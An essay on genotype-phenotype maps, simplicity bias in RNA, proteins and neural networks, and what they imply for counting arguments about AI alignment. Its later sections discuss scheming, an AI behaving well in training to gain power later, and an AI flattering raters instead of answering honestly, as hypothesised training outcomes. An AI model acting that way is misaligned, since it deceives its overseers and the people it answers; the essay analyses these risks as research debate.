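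Dingle and colleagues extended the comparison to lengths of up to 126 letters, using a database of RNAs that do not code for proteins. One copy of every possible 126-letter sequence would weigh more than the observable universe. At every length, the sizes of the natural neutral sets closely followed those of random sequences and were far from those of structures picked with equal probability from a list. At length 55 there are about 4 × 10¹² structures, and about 0.1% of them account for roughly three quarters of all sequences and a similar share of the natural structures. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA that cuts itself, has three stems, which is close to the most likely number for a random sequence of that length, while the average over all possible structures is about ten.

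The match has some weak points. Dingle and colleagues used the same program to fold both the natural and the random sequences, so a bias in the program could make them look alike. More than half of the database entries of length 55 were regions that other software had only predicted to be functional. The team therefore repeated the comparison with a smaller set of RNAs whose structure is known to matter, and got much the same result. They also looked at 214 structures that other researchers had determined by experiment. In most of these, the number of stems was within one standard deviation of the average for random sequences. Natural RNAs had slightly more paired letters than random ones, possibly because of selection for stability.

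Dingle and colleagues suggest that many secondary structures are good enough for a given job, so evolution settles on one that mutation supplies often and then refines particular letters of the sequence. If that is right, a list of phenotypes is the wrong baseline for predicting what a search through genotypes will find. The RNA result shows that the large group of common structures is easy to find, but any particular structure may not be. Jörg and colleagues point out that the long-stemmed hairpin, which cells use to regulate genes, is an exception because its many base pairs constrain the sequence so tightly that few sequences fold into it.

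### Coarse phenotypes and molecules with several folds

Fewer sequences work than have the right secondary structure, because a molecule can keep its base pairs and still lose its function, as some mutants of the hammerhead ribozyme do. If the twelve-letter hairpin also needed two particular letters in its loop, only about one in sixteen of its 218,567 sequences would qualify. Estimates of the number of working ribozyme sequences have to include such requirements.

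In another respect, secondary structure is very detailed. The hairpins `(((....)))..`, `.(((....))).` and `..(((....)))` count as three phenotypes, although they differ only in where the loose ends are. Treating them as one phenotype would give it 554,123 sequences and raise the share of all sequences from 1.3% to 3.3%. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, used such coarse shapes for natural RNAs of 40 to 126 letters and found that natural RNAs have only shapes that random sequences produce often. The pattern therefore holds at more than one level of detail, but any count or share depends on the level chosen.

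A second objection is that heat makes a real RNA molecule move between several folds. The time it spends in each depends on the fold's free energy. At body temperature, a fold whose free energy is 1 kilocalorie per mole above that of the most stable fold is about a fifth as common. A map that records only the most stable fold leaves the others out.

In *The non-deterministic genotype–phenotype map of RNA secondary structure*, García-Galindo, Ahnert and Martin (2023) gave each sequence a probability for every fold instead of a single structure. They defined the size of a fold's neutral set as the sum of its probabilities over all sequences, so a sequence that spends 60% of its time in one fold and 40% in another adds 0.6 to the first set and 0.4 to the second. For sequences of length 12, the number of phenotypes rose from 48 to 271, counting the unfolded chain in both cases. The sizes of the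 neutral sets still differed by orders of magnitude. Most of the structures in the single-structure map had larger neutral sets in the new one, and the rare ones gained most.

Robustness fell, however, because a mutation can now shift the proportions of the folds without replacing the main one, and even an unmutated sequence spends only part of its time in any given fold. Sappington and Mohanty (2024), in *Probabilistic Genotype-Phenotype Maps Reveal Mutational Robustness of RNA Folding*, found the same drop in GC sequences of length 20 at 20, 37 and 70 °C, and it was larger at higher temperatures. For frequent folds, robustness stayed well above what a random assignment of folds to sequences would give. For rare folds it came close to that level, so sequences that share a rare fold have little tendency to be neighbours. The older map overstates robustness, particularly for these rare folds.

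How much these fluctuations matter depends on what the molecule has to do. *Random and Natural Non-Coding RNA Have Similar Structural Motif Patterns* cites an earlier analysis in which the details of a fold fluctuated while its overall shape changed little, so a molecule that needs only the overall shape may tolerate the fluctuations. Martin and Ahnert (2021), in *Insertions and deletions in the RNA sequence–structure map*, contrast molecules that need a single stable fold with riboswitches, which may need several. But if a molecule must hold one fold 99% of the time, sequences for which that fold is merely the most likely no longer count, and the neutral set shrinks.

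## The case that simple outcomes take most of the space

Among RNA structures of length 20, the most common has about 10¹⁰ times as many sequences as the rarest, and *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* cites estimates that this ratio exceeds 10⁵⁰ at length 100. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and colleagues including Kamaludin Dingle and Chico Camargo think that such gaps follow a general rule, in RNA and far beyond it. On their account, the largest share of the space an outcome can have falls exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. The small-target argument depends on a link of this kind between an outcome's simplicity and its share of the space.

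### Random typing at a computer

Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with 50 keys. Its chance of typing any particular text of 1,000 characters is 1 in 50¹⁰⁰⁰, whether the text is orderly or a jumble. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a program, orderly outputs become far more likely. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of `print "01" 500 times;`, a 21-character program that produces a string of 1,000 alternating digits. The chance of typing this program is 1 in 50²¹, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, which is tiny but still more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ times the chance of typing the digits directly.

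Algorithmic probability is the chance that a random program produces a given output. If a coin flip decides each bit, and no program is the beginning of another, a program of length l has probability 2⁻ˡ. The shortest program for an output x has length K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, so the probability of x is at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs can produce x too, but Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that all of them together raise the probability by no more than a constant factor. This is the coding theorem:

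2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

The constant c is the same for every output.

The theorem applies to a universal computer, which can run any program, and RNA folding is not one. K(x) also cannot be calculated in general, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, therefore derived a weaker result for ordinary maps.

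Suppose 1/1,024 of the inputs produce a particular output. Anyone who has the map can run every input through it, find each output's share of the inputs, and assign shorter code words to more common outputs. A standard scheme gives an output with share P a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits, which is 11 bits here. The map and those 11 bits together fully describe the output. An output that takes 50 bits to describe, even for someone who has the map, therefore cannot have a share much above 2⁻⁵⁰.

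If the map itself is simple, having it saves little, and the 50 bits are close to the output's ordinary complexity. With a computable estimate in place of the true K, the result is the simplicity-bias bound:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here a and b depend on the map but not on x. With a = 1, 20 extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If b is also 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits can take up at most about a thousandth of the inputs, and one with 30 bits at most about a billionth.

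Researchers usually estimate K with Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods used in zip files. It splits a string of binary digits into chunks, starting a new chunk whenever the digits stop repeating an earlier pattern, so a repetitive string has few chunks and an irregular one has many. For RNA structures, Dingle and colleagues write each dot as 00 and the two brackets as 10 and 01, then compress the result. They choose a so that the ceiling for the most complex outputs roughly equals the average share. For RNA of length 55, this gives a = 0.32, so each extra bit of compressed length lowers the ceiling by less than a factor of two. Twenty extra bits lower it about 84-fold, and a millionfold drop takes about 62 bits. In a model of plant growth, a is 0.13, so each extra bit lowers the ceiling even less.

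The bound also requires many outputs, and many more inputs than outputs. The map has to be nonlinear, because a linear one shows no bias towards any output. It must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression method can't shorten. Most importantly, the map's own rules must be short compared with the outputs.

Dingle and colleagues built a map that breaks this last condition. It multiplies a string of 32 binary digits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random plus and minus ones, then turns each number in the result into a 0 or a 1. More than half the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the outputs' complexity did not predict which ones these were, because that depended on the details of the matrix. When the team generated the matrix from one simple row instead, simplicity bias appeared. Very unequal shares therefore do not show that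 simple outcomes have the largest shares.

### Why the bound is only a ceiling

A simple outcome can have a share far below the bound. The long-stemmed RNA hairpin is probably an example, since it is easy to describe but few sequences fold into it. A small share therefore does not prove that an outcome is complex. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* even treats an abundance of simple but rare outcomes as a sign of simplicity bias.

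Outputs far below the upper bound on probability can be numerous without taking up much of the space. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it, and most inputs are not simple. A random input therefore usually gives an output fairly near the bound, while an output picked from a list of all outputs may lie far below it.

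The bound also applies to each output separately. The number of possible strings roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a = 1, adding ten bits gives about 1,024 times as many outputs but lowers the bound on each by a factor of 1,024, so the total share of the space available to each level of complexity stays about the same. Simple outcomes can therefore take up far more of the space than their number suggests without taking up most of it.

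### Symmetric proteins and natural RNA

Many proteins work in clusters that assemble themselves when patches on their surfaces stick together. Johnston and colleagues took more than 34,000 protein complexes from a public database and measured each one's complexity as the smallest number of different patches needed to build it. Among complexes of six proteins, the most common structures needed few different patches and were highly symmetric, although symmetric structures are much rarer among all possible six-part complexes.

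Natural selection might have favoured symmetry, so the team simulated a case in which it could not. They used polyominoes, which are flat shapes made of square tiles, and a genome of binary digits determined which edges stuck together. Fitness depended only on size and was highest at 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes were equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn, yet these made up about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. On average, each of the 17 took over about 330,000 times as often as each of the others. The frequencies of shapes in a sample of 100 million random genomes closely predicted which shapes evolved.

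A symmetric shape uses the same kind of edge repeatedly, so fewer parts of the genome need particular values and the rest can vary. Measuring complexity by the number of edges makes this result almost inevitable, but Johnston and colleagues report the same pattern with other measures. Their simulations show that mutation can produce a strong preference for symmetry without selection. The simulations cannot rule out a role for selection in real proteins, and the team attributes some of the close match between proteins and polyominoes to chance.

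RNA of length 30 has about three million possible structures, but the 40,554 natural sequences in one database fold into only 17,603 of them, mostly ones that compress well. A structure's frequency in the database had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For coarse shapes at length 100, the correlation was 0.92, although the natural sequences had only about 16 different shapes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports that, at length 126, all 68 coarse shapes in a database of functional RNA are among the 96 most common of about 10¹² possible shapes.

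Johnston and colleagues also tested a model of yeast cell division, in which the phenotype is a curve rather than a shape. The model uses 60 equations with 156 parameters to calculate how the amount of a key protein complex changes over time. Across five million random parameter settings, the curve produced by the natural values was both the simplest and the most common. This is weaker evidence, because each random setting multiplied the natural values by factors between 0.25 and 2, which may have favoured the natural curve. The team also expects the argument to fail for traits that depend on many genes, where mutations may push the trait about equally in every direction.

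The 2026 paper *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports that phenotypes still take up unequal shares of genotype space when each genotype has a probability for every phenotype. This holds in polyominoes and a simplified model of protein folding, as it does in RNA.

### Biomorphs

Richard Dawkins invented biomorphs for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much selection can achieve in small steps. They are branching line drawings, some of which look like trees or insects. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and a ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. Martin and colleagues drew all 46,118,408 genotypes within a fixed range of values and reduced each drawing to a grid of 30 × 30 pixels, which left about 9.8 million different figures.

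A figure with few rounds of branching leaves some genes unused, and each unused gene can take any of seven values. The figures are also symmetric about a vertical line, so reversing the genes for sideways direction changes nothing and usually doubles the count. A simplified version of the model gives these sizes:

| Rounds of branching | Unused genes | Genotypes per figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 × 7⁵ = 33,614 |
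| 3 | 3 | 2 × 7³ = 686 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 2 |

The full enumeration showed a similar pattern, in which some simple figures were rare but no complex figure was common. Unused genes explain only part of the bias towards simple figures, because a weaker bias remained when Martin and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at eight. For example, many combinations of overlapping lines can still produce a single vertical line.

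About nine million of the figures have exactly two genotypes each. Each of these figures takes up only about 1 part in 23 million of the space, but together they take up about 39%. A random genotype therefore often produces a complex figure, though almost never a particular one.

Most of the figures Dawkins illustrated are complex, with neutral sets of about two genotypes. Simplicity bias cannot explain why one of these would evolve instead of another, since their shares of genotype space are nearly equal. Dawkins once failed to record the genotype of an insect-like figure and had great trouble breeding it again. Martin and colleagues examined a similar beetle, which has four genotypes and a share of about 9 × 10⁻⁸. One of the shortest routes from a dot to the beetle takes 13 mutations. With 18 possible mutations at each step, the chance of following that exact route at random is about 5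 × 10⁻¹⁷. However, selection can reach the beetle quickly if every step raises fitness.

### The arrival of the frequent

Selection can only favour variants that mutation has already produced. Schaper and Louis studied the case where some phenotypes arise much more often than others, and found that the typical wait for a new phenotype is inversely proportional to the probability that a mutation from the current phenotype produces it.

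In one of Schaper and Louis's simulations, a population of 1,000 RNA sequences of length 12 started with a structure that could mutate into two fitter ones. On average, 6.7% of mutations led to the first structure and 0.15% to the second, so the second took about 45 times as long to appear. No single mutation led from one to the other. The frequent structure usually took over the population first, even when the rare one was much fitter. Schaper and Louis call this "the arrival of the frequent".

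At higher mutation rates, the rare structure appeared more regularly. But it was also less robust than its competitor, so more of its offspring were defective.

The waits are much longer for longer sequences. At length 20, a population found the most common accessible structures within about 1,000 generations, but more than 42% of the accessible ones had not appeared after two billion. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over 10¹³ generations. But a large share of the whole space does not guarantee a short wait. The neutral component in this simulation bordered only about three quarters of all structures, and some of the missing ones were common elsewhere in the space.

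Martin and colleagues repeated the two-target test with 500 biomorphs and got the same result. Mutation produced the fitter target about a fiftieth as often as the less fit one, and in most runs the less fit target took over before the fitter one appeared. They point out that even infinite fitness would not have made the fitter target appear sooner.

Gradient descent does not depend on random variants arising, so the arrival of the frequent applies to AI only if training tends to find the same functions that random weights commonly produce.

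### Simple functions in neural networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a small neural network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be set in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such lists. The researchers drew random weights for the network up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

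All the common functions had low complexity. Their shares of the space closely fitted the formula 1/(88.7 r), where r is a function's rank by frequency, so the most common function takes up about 1.1%. Extended to every function, the formula gives shares that span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws give almost no information about functions rarer than one in ten billion. A larger network that sorted 1,000 photographs showed a similar link between complexity and probability.

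Valle Pérez and colleagues wanted to explain why neural networks work on examples they have not seen. A network often has far more weights than training examples, so it could fit those examples in many ways, most of which would fail on new ones. If most real problems have simple solutions, a bias towards simple functions would largely explain why networks succeed. But the researchers could not vary the bias in their experiment, so some other property of the network might have been responsible.

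In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, which works with a certain type of unit. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random from these does no better than guessing on the test half. When the correct function was simple, the ordinary network did well and the network with the weaker preference did significantly worse. Both did badly when the correct function was complex.

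The weaker bias was still very large. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average share. Even so, simple functions did not take up most of the space, because complex functions were so numerous that they dominated the random draws. In the ordinary network, each extra bit of complexity reduced a function's share by almost exactly the factor by which it increased the number of functions, so random weights gave functions of nearly every level of complexity about equally often.

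*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the paper by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), reports that networks trained on images of digits and objects also did worse when the bias was weaker. It cites evidence that gradient descent finds particular functions with roughly the same probability as random sampling restricted to weights that fit the training data. The analogy with evolution depends on this connection, though the evidence comes from classifiers much smaller than current language models. The paper also cites work that found simplicity bias in transformers, the type of network behind language models, but Mingard and colleagues think that much of the success of models like GPT-4 comes from other biases. Louis similarly says in the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* that a general bias towards simplicity cannot explain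 why one network design does better than another on particular data.

### How complex values are in the map's own terms

If this account is right, it is a mistake to count the possible values an AI could have and treat them as equally likely. If all outcomes had been equally likely, the 17 symmetric polyominoes would have come up about once in 770,000 times, and they came up about three times in ten. But the account also supports the small-target argument, because it extends the link between long descriptions and small shares from coin flips to any map with simple rules.

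However, the ceiling applies to one exact outcome, and many different functions might count as good. Their combined share could be much larger, as with the nine million rare biomorphs. Sorting all functions into "good" and "bad" does not settle how large that share is, even though either label takes only one bit. The sorting rule would contain the long description of good values, so the map would no longer be simple and the bound would allow any share.

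The relevant complexity also depends on the map. The design of an untrained network has a short description, so random weights would almost never give it human values. But if the map is the whole training process, which turns random starting weights into a trained network, then its rules include the training data, and the long description can be in the map, as it is in the music box. The relevant length is the number of additional bits needed to specify good values, given the training process and its data.

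Mingard and colleagues' analysis of small networks suggests that training approximately eliminates the functions that do not fit the data and leaves the relative shares of the others unchanged. Suppose that answering honestly and answering to please the raters fit an AI's training data equally well. If pleasing the raters takes 20 fewer bits to specify and a is 1, the ceiling on its share is about a million times higher. If honesty takes fewer bits, honesty has the higher ceiling. A network that has already learned a great deal about people might need few extra bits for either, and nobody has measured these lengths in a large model.

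## The case that aim matters more than target size

William MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and rejected what he took to be its classic argument, that aligned goals are a small part of the space of possible goals. He wrote that most directions in which someone can fire a gun miss the target, but we can infer little from that about how often a person who is aiming will hit it. He objects only to judging the odds by the size of the target, and doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He has put the existential risk from it at between 1% and 10%.

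Rogero (2025), in *Labs lack the tools to course-correct*, replies that the odds depend on how hard the target is for this shooter to hit and how well the shooter can aim. Rogero had earlier compared aligning an AI to firing a musket at the Moon. In this analogy, training on human data replaces the musket with a rocket launcher, which still isn't enough. Even a proper rocket will miss if its crew points it straight at the Moon, and it doesn't carry enough fuel to correct its course afterwards. Rogero thinks nobody has yet invented the equivalent of orbital mechanics for AI.

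The Moon takes up about one in 200,000 of all the directions in which a gun can point, a share of about 17.6 bits. A target half a metre wide and 55 metres away takes up the same share, and a good shot will usually hit it. A musket ball can't reach the Moon, however. Rogero's reply is therefore about reach, and the two writers agree more about share than they seem to. They disagree about whether training can get an AI to good values from where it starts.

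### Proteins and minds

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares the small-target argument to the creationist claim, close to Salisbury's, that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found. Gyges finds two mistakes in the calculation behind the creationist claim. First, it gives the probability that all the information in a protein appears at once, but selection accumulates that information over many generations by discarding harmful mutations. Gyges likens this mistake to arguing that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Second, the calculation treats working proteins as unrelated. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting one from the other is fairly easy, however unlikely either would be to arise from scratch.

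According to Gyges, people who expect AI to kill everyone make the same mistakes about minds. Developers build an AI using data that people wrote, usually by modifying a system that already works, rather than drawing one at random from all possible minds. An untrained network with random weights produces noise. Gyges thinks it would be hard to build anything that seems intelligent without giving it a great deal of information about humans and what they value.

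Gyges quotes passages that do sound as if they describe random draws, including one about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function", and sees the milder statements as a retreat made under challenge. This reading of Yudkowsky and Soares is only partly fair, because their argument from how training works doesn't depend on a random draw.

The parallel is also weaker evidence about AI than about proteins. Salisbury's target was any working protein, and evolution could use whichever ones it found. Good values are a target someone chose in advance. As with RNA structures, a search can easily find some member of a large group but fail to find a particular one.

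Selection also supplies information only about what it tests. A broken enzyme can kill its cell, so selection tests directly whether enzymes work. If a training process scores two dispositions equally, it gives no information about which one the AI has, however many examples it uses. Suppose human raters compare 100,000 pairs of answers. At one bit per choice, they could supply at most 100,000 bits, many more than the 8,000 in Arbital's imagined specification of worthwhile happiness. But if honesty and flattery would have won the same comparisons, none of those bits would help select honesty over flattery.

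Gyges concedes much of this. Many values that concern humans are bad for humans, and the essay makes no claim about how hard it is to train for the good ones. It does establish that a target's tiny share of all possible minds is not by itself a reason to expect failure. Maynard Smith's answer to Salisbury went further by giving a condition that working proteins had to meet, fN > 1, which biologists could try to check, whereas Gyges offers no such condition for minds.

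### An argument that would rule out learning

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a more technical version of the objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They challenge an argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later, that Joe Carlsmith set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, an AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well in training. There are therefore "more" schemers that score well, so we should expect training to produce one.

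Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new examples. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce them.

Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. The training set had 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

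19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

A function picked at random from these would be right on about one new problem in 20,000. The fraction that gets more than half of the new problems right was so small that the software Belrose and Pope tried could not handle it. Yet trained networks do generalise to new problems. Counting functions also predicts that wider networks, which can express more bad functions, will do worse. In practice they usually do better, at least when researchers adjust the starting weights and step size to suit the width.

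Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an added reward for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one comparison, ordinary training ended at 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while the networks trained to fail near its path all stayed below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Those networks were close to the good ones in weight space, which complicates Gyges's point that working things resemble other working things, since things that fail can resemble them too.

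Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. Elsewhere the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities, as it did with the knob and its two scales. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a 50% chance.

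Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies more on a looser version of the argument: there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. They answer that overfitting once deserved the same weight, and it didn't happen. Some commenters drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a substantial probability of overfitting would have been reasonable before anyone had trained large networks, and that experiments later gave reason to lower it. That seems right to me for the loose version, but it makes the count a starting guess that a modest amount of evidence can overturn.

 

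Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is 0.1% or less. Their parody alone can't justify so low an estimate, because removing a bad reason to expect scheming doesn't show how likely it is. They also rely on the view that an AI's "goal" is a summary of its behaviour, and that the AI has no separate internal component where training could put the wrong goal.

They illustrate this with a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the planner to pick something odd, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers. The example does make scheming look less natural, but it is less reassuring about aim, since the patient still doesn't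 get the operation.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments himself, replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. If some data points lie on a line, that line is only one function, while a vast number of other functions memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But a vast number of programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for padding that does nothing.

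Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long and the data are ten points of 10 bits each. A program that memorises the points must store those 100 bits exactly. The other 900 bits can set its answers on other inputs, so there are 2⁹⁰⁰ such programs, each computing a different function. A line needs only a slope and an intercept, at 10 bits each, and the remaining 980 bits are padding, so 2⁹⁸⁰ programs compute the line. There are therefore 2⁹⁰⁰ memorising functions and only one line, but the programs that compute the line outnumber the memorising programs by 2⁸⁰ to one, or about 10²⁴.

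Counting genotypes instead of phenotypes removes the absurd prediction about overfitting, and it fits the simplicity bias that Louis and colleagues measured in small networks. It doesn't restore the argument for scheming, though, because that argument would now require counting the weight settings that lead to schemers and those that don't. Hubinger accepts that weight space is the right place to count, but also that nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively.

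Alex Turner, an AI researcher, wrote two papers on counting arguments and now calls them irrelevant. Turner agrees with Belrose and Pope that the counting argument for scheming provides roughly no evidence, but blames the counting of functions more than the principle of indifference. Repairing the argument would require estimating the volume of weight space that leads to scheming, allowing for the many weight settings that compute the same function. Turner doubts that Hubinger's earlier arguments were ever about weight settings, because people know so little about those settings.

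Turner's conclusion applies only to models that learn to predict text and then get light training on human ratings. Turner agrees that deliberately training systems for a long time to pursue goals on their own could be a very bad idea.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that Belrose and Pope refuted a mediocre version of the counting argument and that a better one survives. The better version starts from the idea that a network that generalises has found a compact solution instead of storing a long list of answers. If the network has to solve many kinds of problem, the most compact solution may be a single general-purpose search procedure that can pursue any goal it is given. The counting argument then applies to the possible goals of that procedure.

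Belrose and Pope had argued that such a slot is inefficient, since a network does better by specialising in the tasks it faces, and that developers get better results by training a whole network together than by assembling it from separate modules. Wentworth answered that evolution also trained whole organisms together, and they came out very modular. But he also doubts that general-purpose search is the compact solution in current networks, and says that nobody understands search or the biases of training well enough to make the argument formal, so for now the argument is a conjecture about future designs.

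### Which of the fitting solutions training prefers

Suppose that the weight settings that fit the training data are either good or bad, with shares G and B of the whole space, and that training picks among them in proportion to their shares. The chance of a good result is then

G / (G + B)

If G is 10⁻³⁰ and B is 10⁻³³, training gives a good result 99.9% of the time, although a random draw would almost never find one. If the two shares are swapped, the chance falls to 0.1%. The chance depends only on the ratio of G to B, so a small target can still be a likely result. Better training data help by removing bad settings from B.

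One commenter raised an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) against counting arguments. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned the intended rule.

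Another commenter replied that scheming is different. An AI that understands its situation and wants almost anything has a reason to give the right answers in training, so no set of training games would remove it from B. The game-playing AI was far too simple to do this. The same commenter acknowledged that the extra computation a deceptive AI needs to keep track of both the truth and its story might count against schemers, though nobody in the exchange could say by how much.

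Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where most dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same food, so natural selection doesn't favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't need to, because the frog only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. That answer is good for a frog but weaker for an AI that will meet situations its developers never tried, where the two aims could lead to different behavior.

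Rogero doubts that developers have a training signal that would settle such cases. Rogero thinks human behaviour is unsuitable because it comes from a muddle of inconsistent drives, and an AI would have to want to untangle those drives instead of copying the behaviour they produce. MacAskill expects more from repeated correction, in which people align a modest system and then use its help to align a slightly stronger one. Gyges likewise finds it hard to see how things could suddenly go wrong while each step is small.

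Rogero thinks the steps can no longer be corrected once AIs do basically all the research, and is 95% confident that most of the alignment work has to be finished before then.

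## How the rarity of working molecules depends on what counts as working

Estimates of how often a random protein works run from about one in 10¹¹ to fewer than one in 10⁷⁷. Some of that gap comes from the experiments, but much of it comes from what each researcher required a protein to do. Proteins are the best-studied case of how much the choice of requirement changes a target's size. "Good values" is at least as open to interpretation. It could mean one exact set of values, a family of similar ones, or anything that leads to a good future.

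### Chains folded on a grid

A protein folds largely because some of its amino acids avoid water and collect in the core, while others tolerate water and stay on the surface. Hao Li, Robert Helling, Chao Tang and Ned Wingreen (1996) built a model that keeps only this distinction. Its chains have 27 units, each either H (avoids water) or P (tolerates it), and fill a cube of 3 × 3 × 3 cells. A chain can run through the cube in 51,704 ways, not counting rotations, reflections and reversals.

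In the folding model that Tang describes in *Simple Models of the Protein Folding Problem*, two units that touch without being next to each other along the chain contribute an energy of −2.3 if both are H, −1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. The chain takes the shape with the lowest total energy, and if two shapes tie for the lowest, it counts as having no fold. The team tried all 2²⁷ sequences, about 134 million, and 4.75% of them had a single lowest-energy shape.

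A shape's designability is the number of sequences that fold into it. The average was 62, but 4,256 shapes had none and the most designable had 3,794. If the shapes had differed only by chance, the probability of any shape having more than 120 sequences would have been about two in a million. Even the most designable shape accounts for only about one in 35,000 sequences, or 15 bits.

Tang explains the differences with a simpler version of the model, which represents each shape as a string with 1 for core positions and 0 for surface positions, and each sequence as a string with 1 for H and 0 for P. The energy is the number of positions where the two strings differ, so a sequence folds into the shape nearest to it in Hamming space. A shape that resembles few others is the nearest shape for most of the sequences around it, while a shape that resembles many others is nearest for fewer. The most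 designable shapes also tend to be stable and regular, with parallel runs like those in real proteins.

The share of sequences that fold depends heavily on what counts as folding. With twenty kinds of amino acid instead of two, exact ties are rare, and about 96.7% of sequences have a single best shape. But the next-best shape often has almost the same energy, so heat would keep the chain moving between the two. If the best shape's energy must be lower by at least 0.4 times the typical thermal energy, the share falls to about 30%, and at 0.8 times it falls to 8%. The choice of grid also matters. When *Local Interactions and Protein Folding* counted all shapes instead of only compact ones, the average designability was 82.1 on a square grid and 4.5 on a triangular one.

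### Random proteins that bind ATP

The most direct way to estimate the share of proteins that work is to make random ones and test them. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with 80 random amino acids and each attached to the RNA that encoded it. They washed the proteins over ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, kept the ones that stuck, used the attached RNA to copy them, and repeated the process. They found four kinds of ATP-binding protein, unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein.

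Four in 6 × 10¹² is about one in 10¹², but Szostak puts the share at about one in 10¹¹ in an interview with ASBMB Today. Both figures need far less extrapolation than the other estimates. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) reports that the best of the improved proteins bound ATP tightly and bound other molecules of its type at least a thousand times more weakly. But Brem also notes that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP. If so, 10¹¹ random proteins without RNA might include none that bind it.

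Binding is also an undemanding function. Chaput and Szostak report in *Evolutionary optimization of a nonbiological ATP binding protein for improved folding stability* that one of the proteins, after further selection for tight binding, dissolved too poorly for them to characterise it physically. Such a protein passes a binding test but might be useless in a cell.

Relaxing the requirement makes binders much more common. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* describes an experiment in which 22 million viruses each displayed a short random chain. Sixteen different chains bound a chosen antibody, or about one in a million, and a gentler wash would have kept more. *The Origins and Functions of De Novo Genes* gives a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² for binding one chosen target and argues that binding any molecule in a cell must be much more common. A new protein that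 can succeed by binding any useful partner has thousands of possible targets, rather than a single required one such as ATP.

The result also depends on how researchers generate the random sequences. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes two libraries of a small binding protein, each with parts of the sequence randomised using a different set of amino acids. Three rounds of selection enriched working proteins from one library, but five rounds did not enrich them from the other.

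### Estimates that start from a working enzyme

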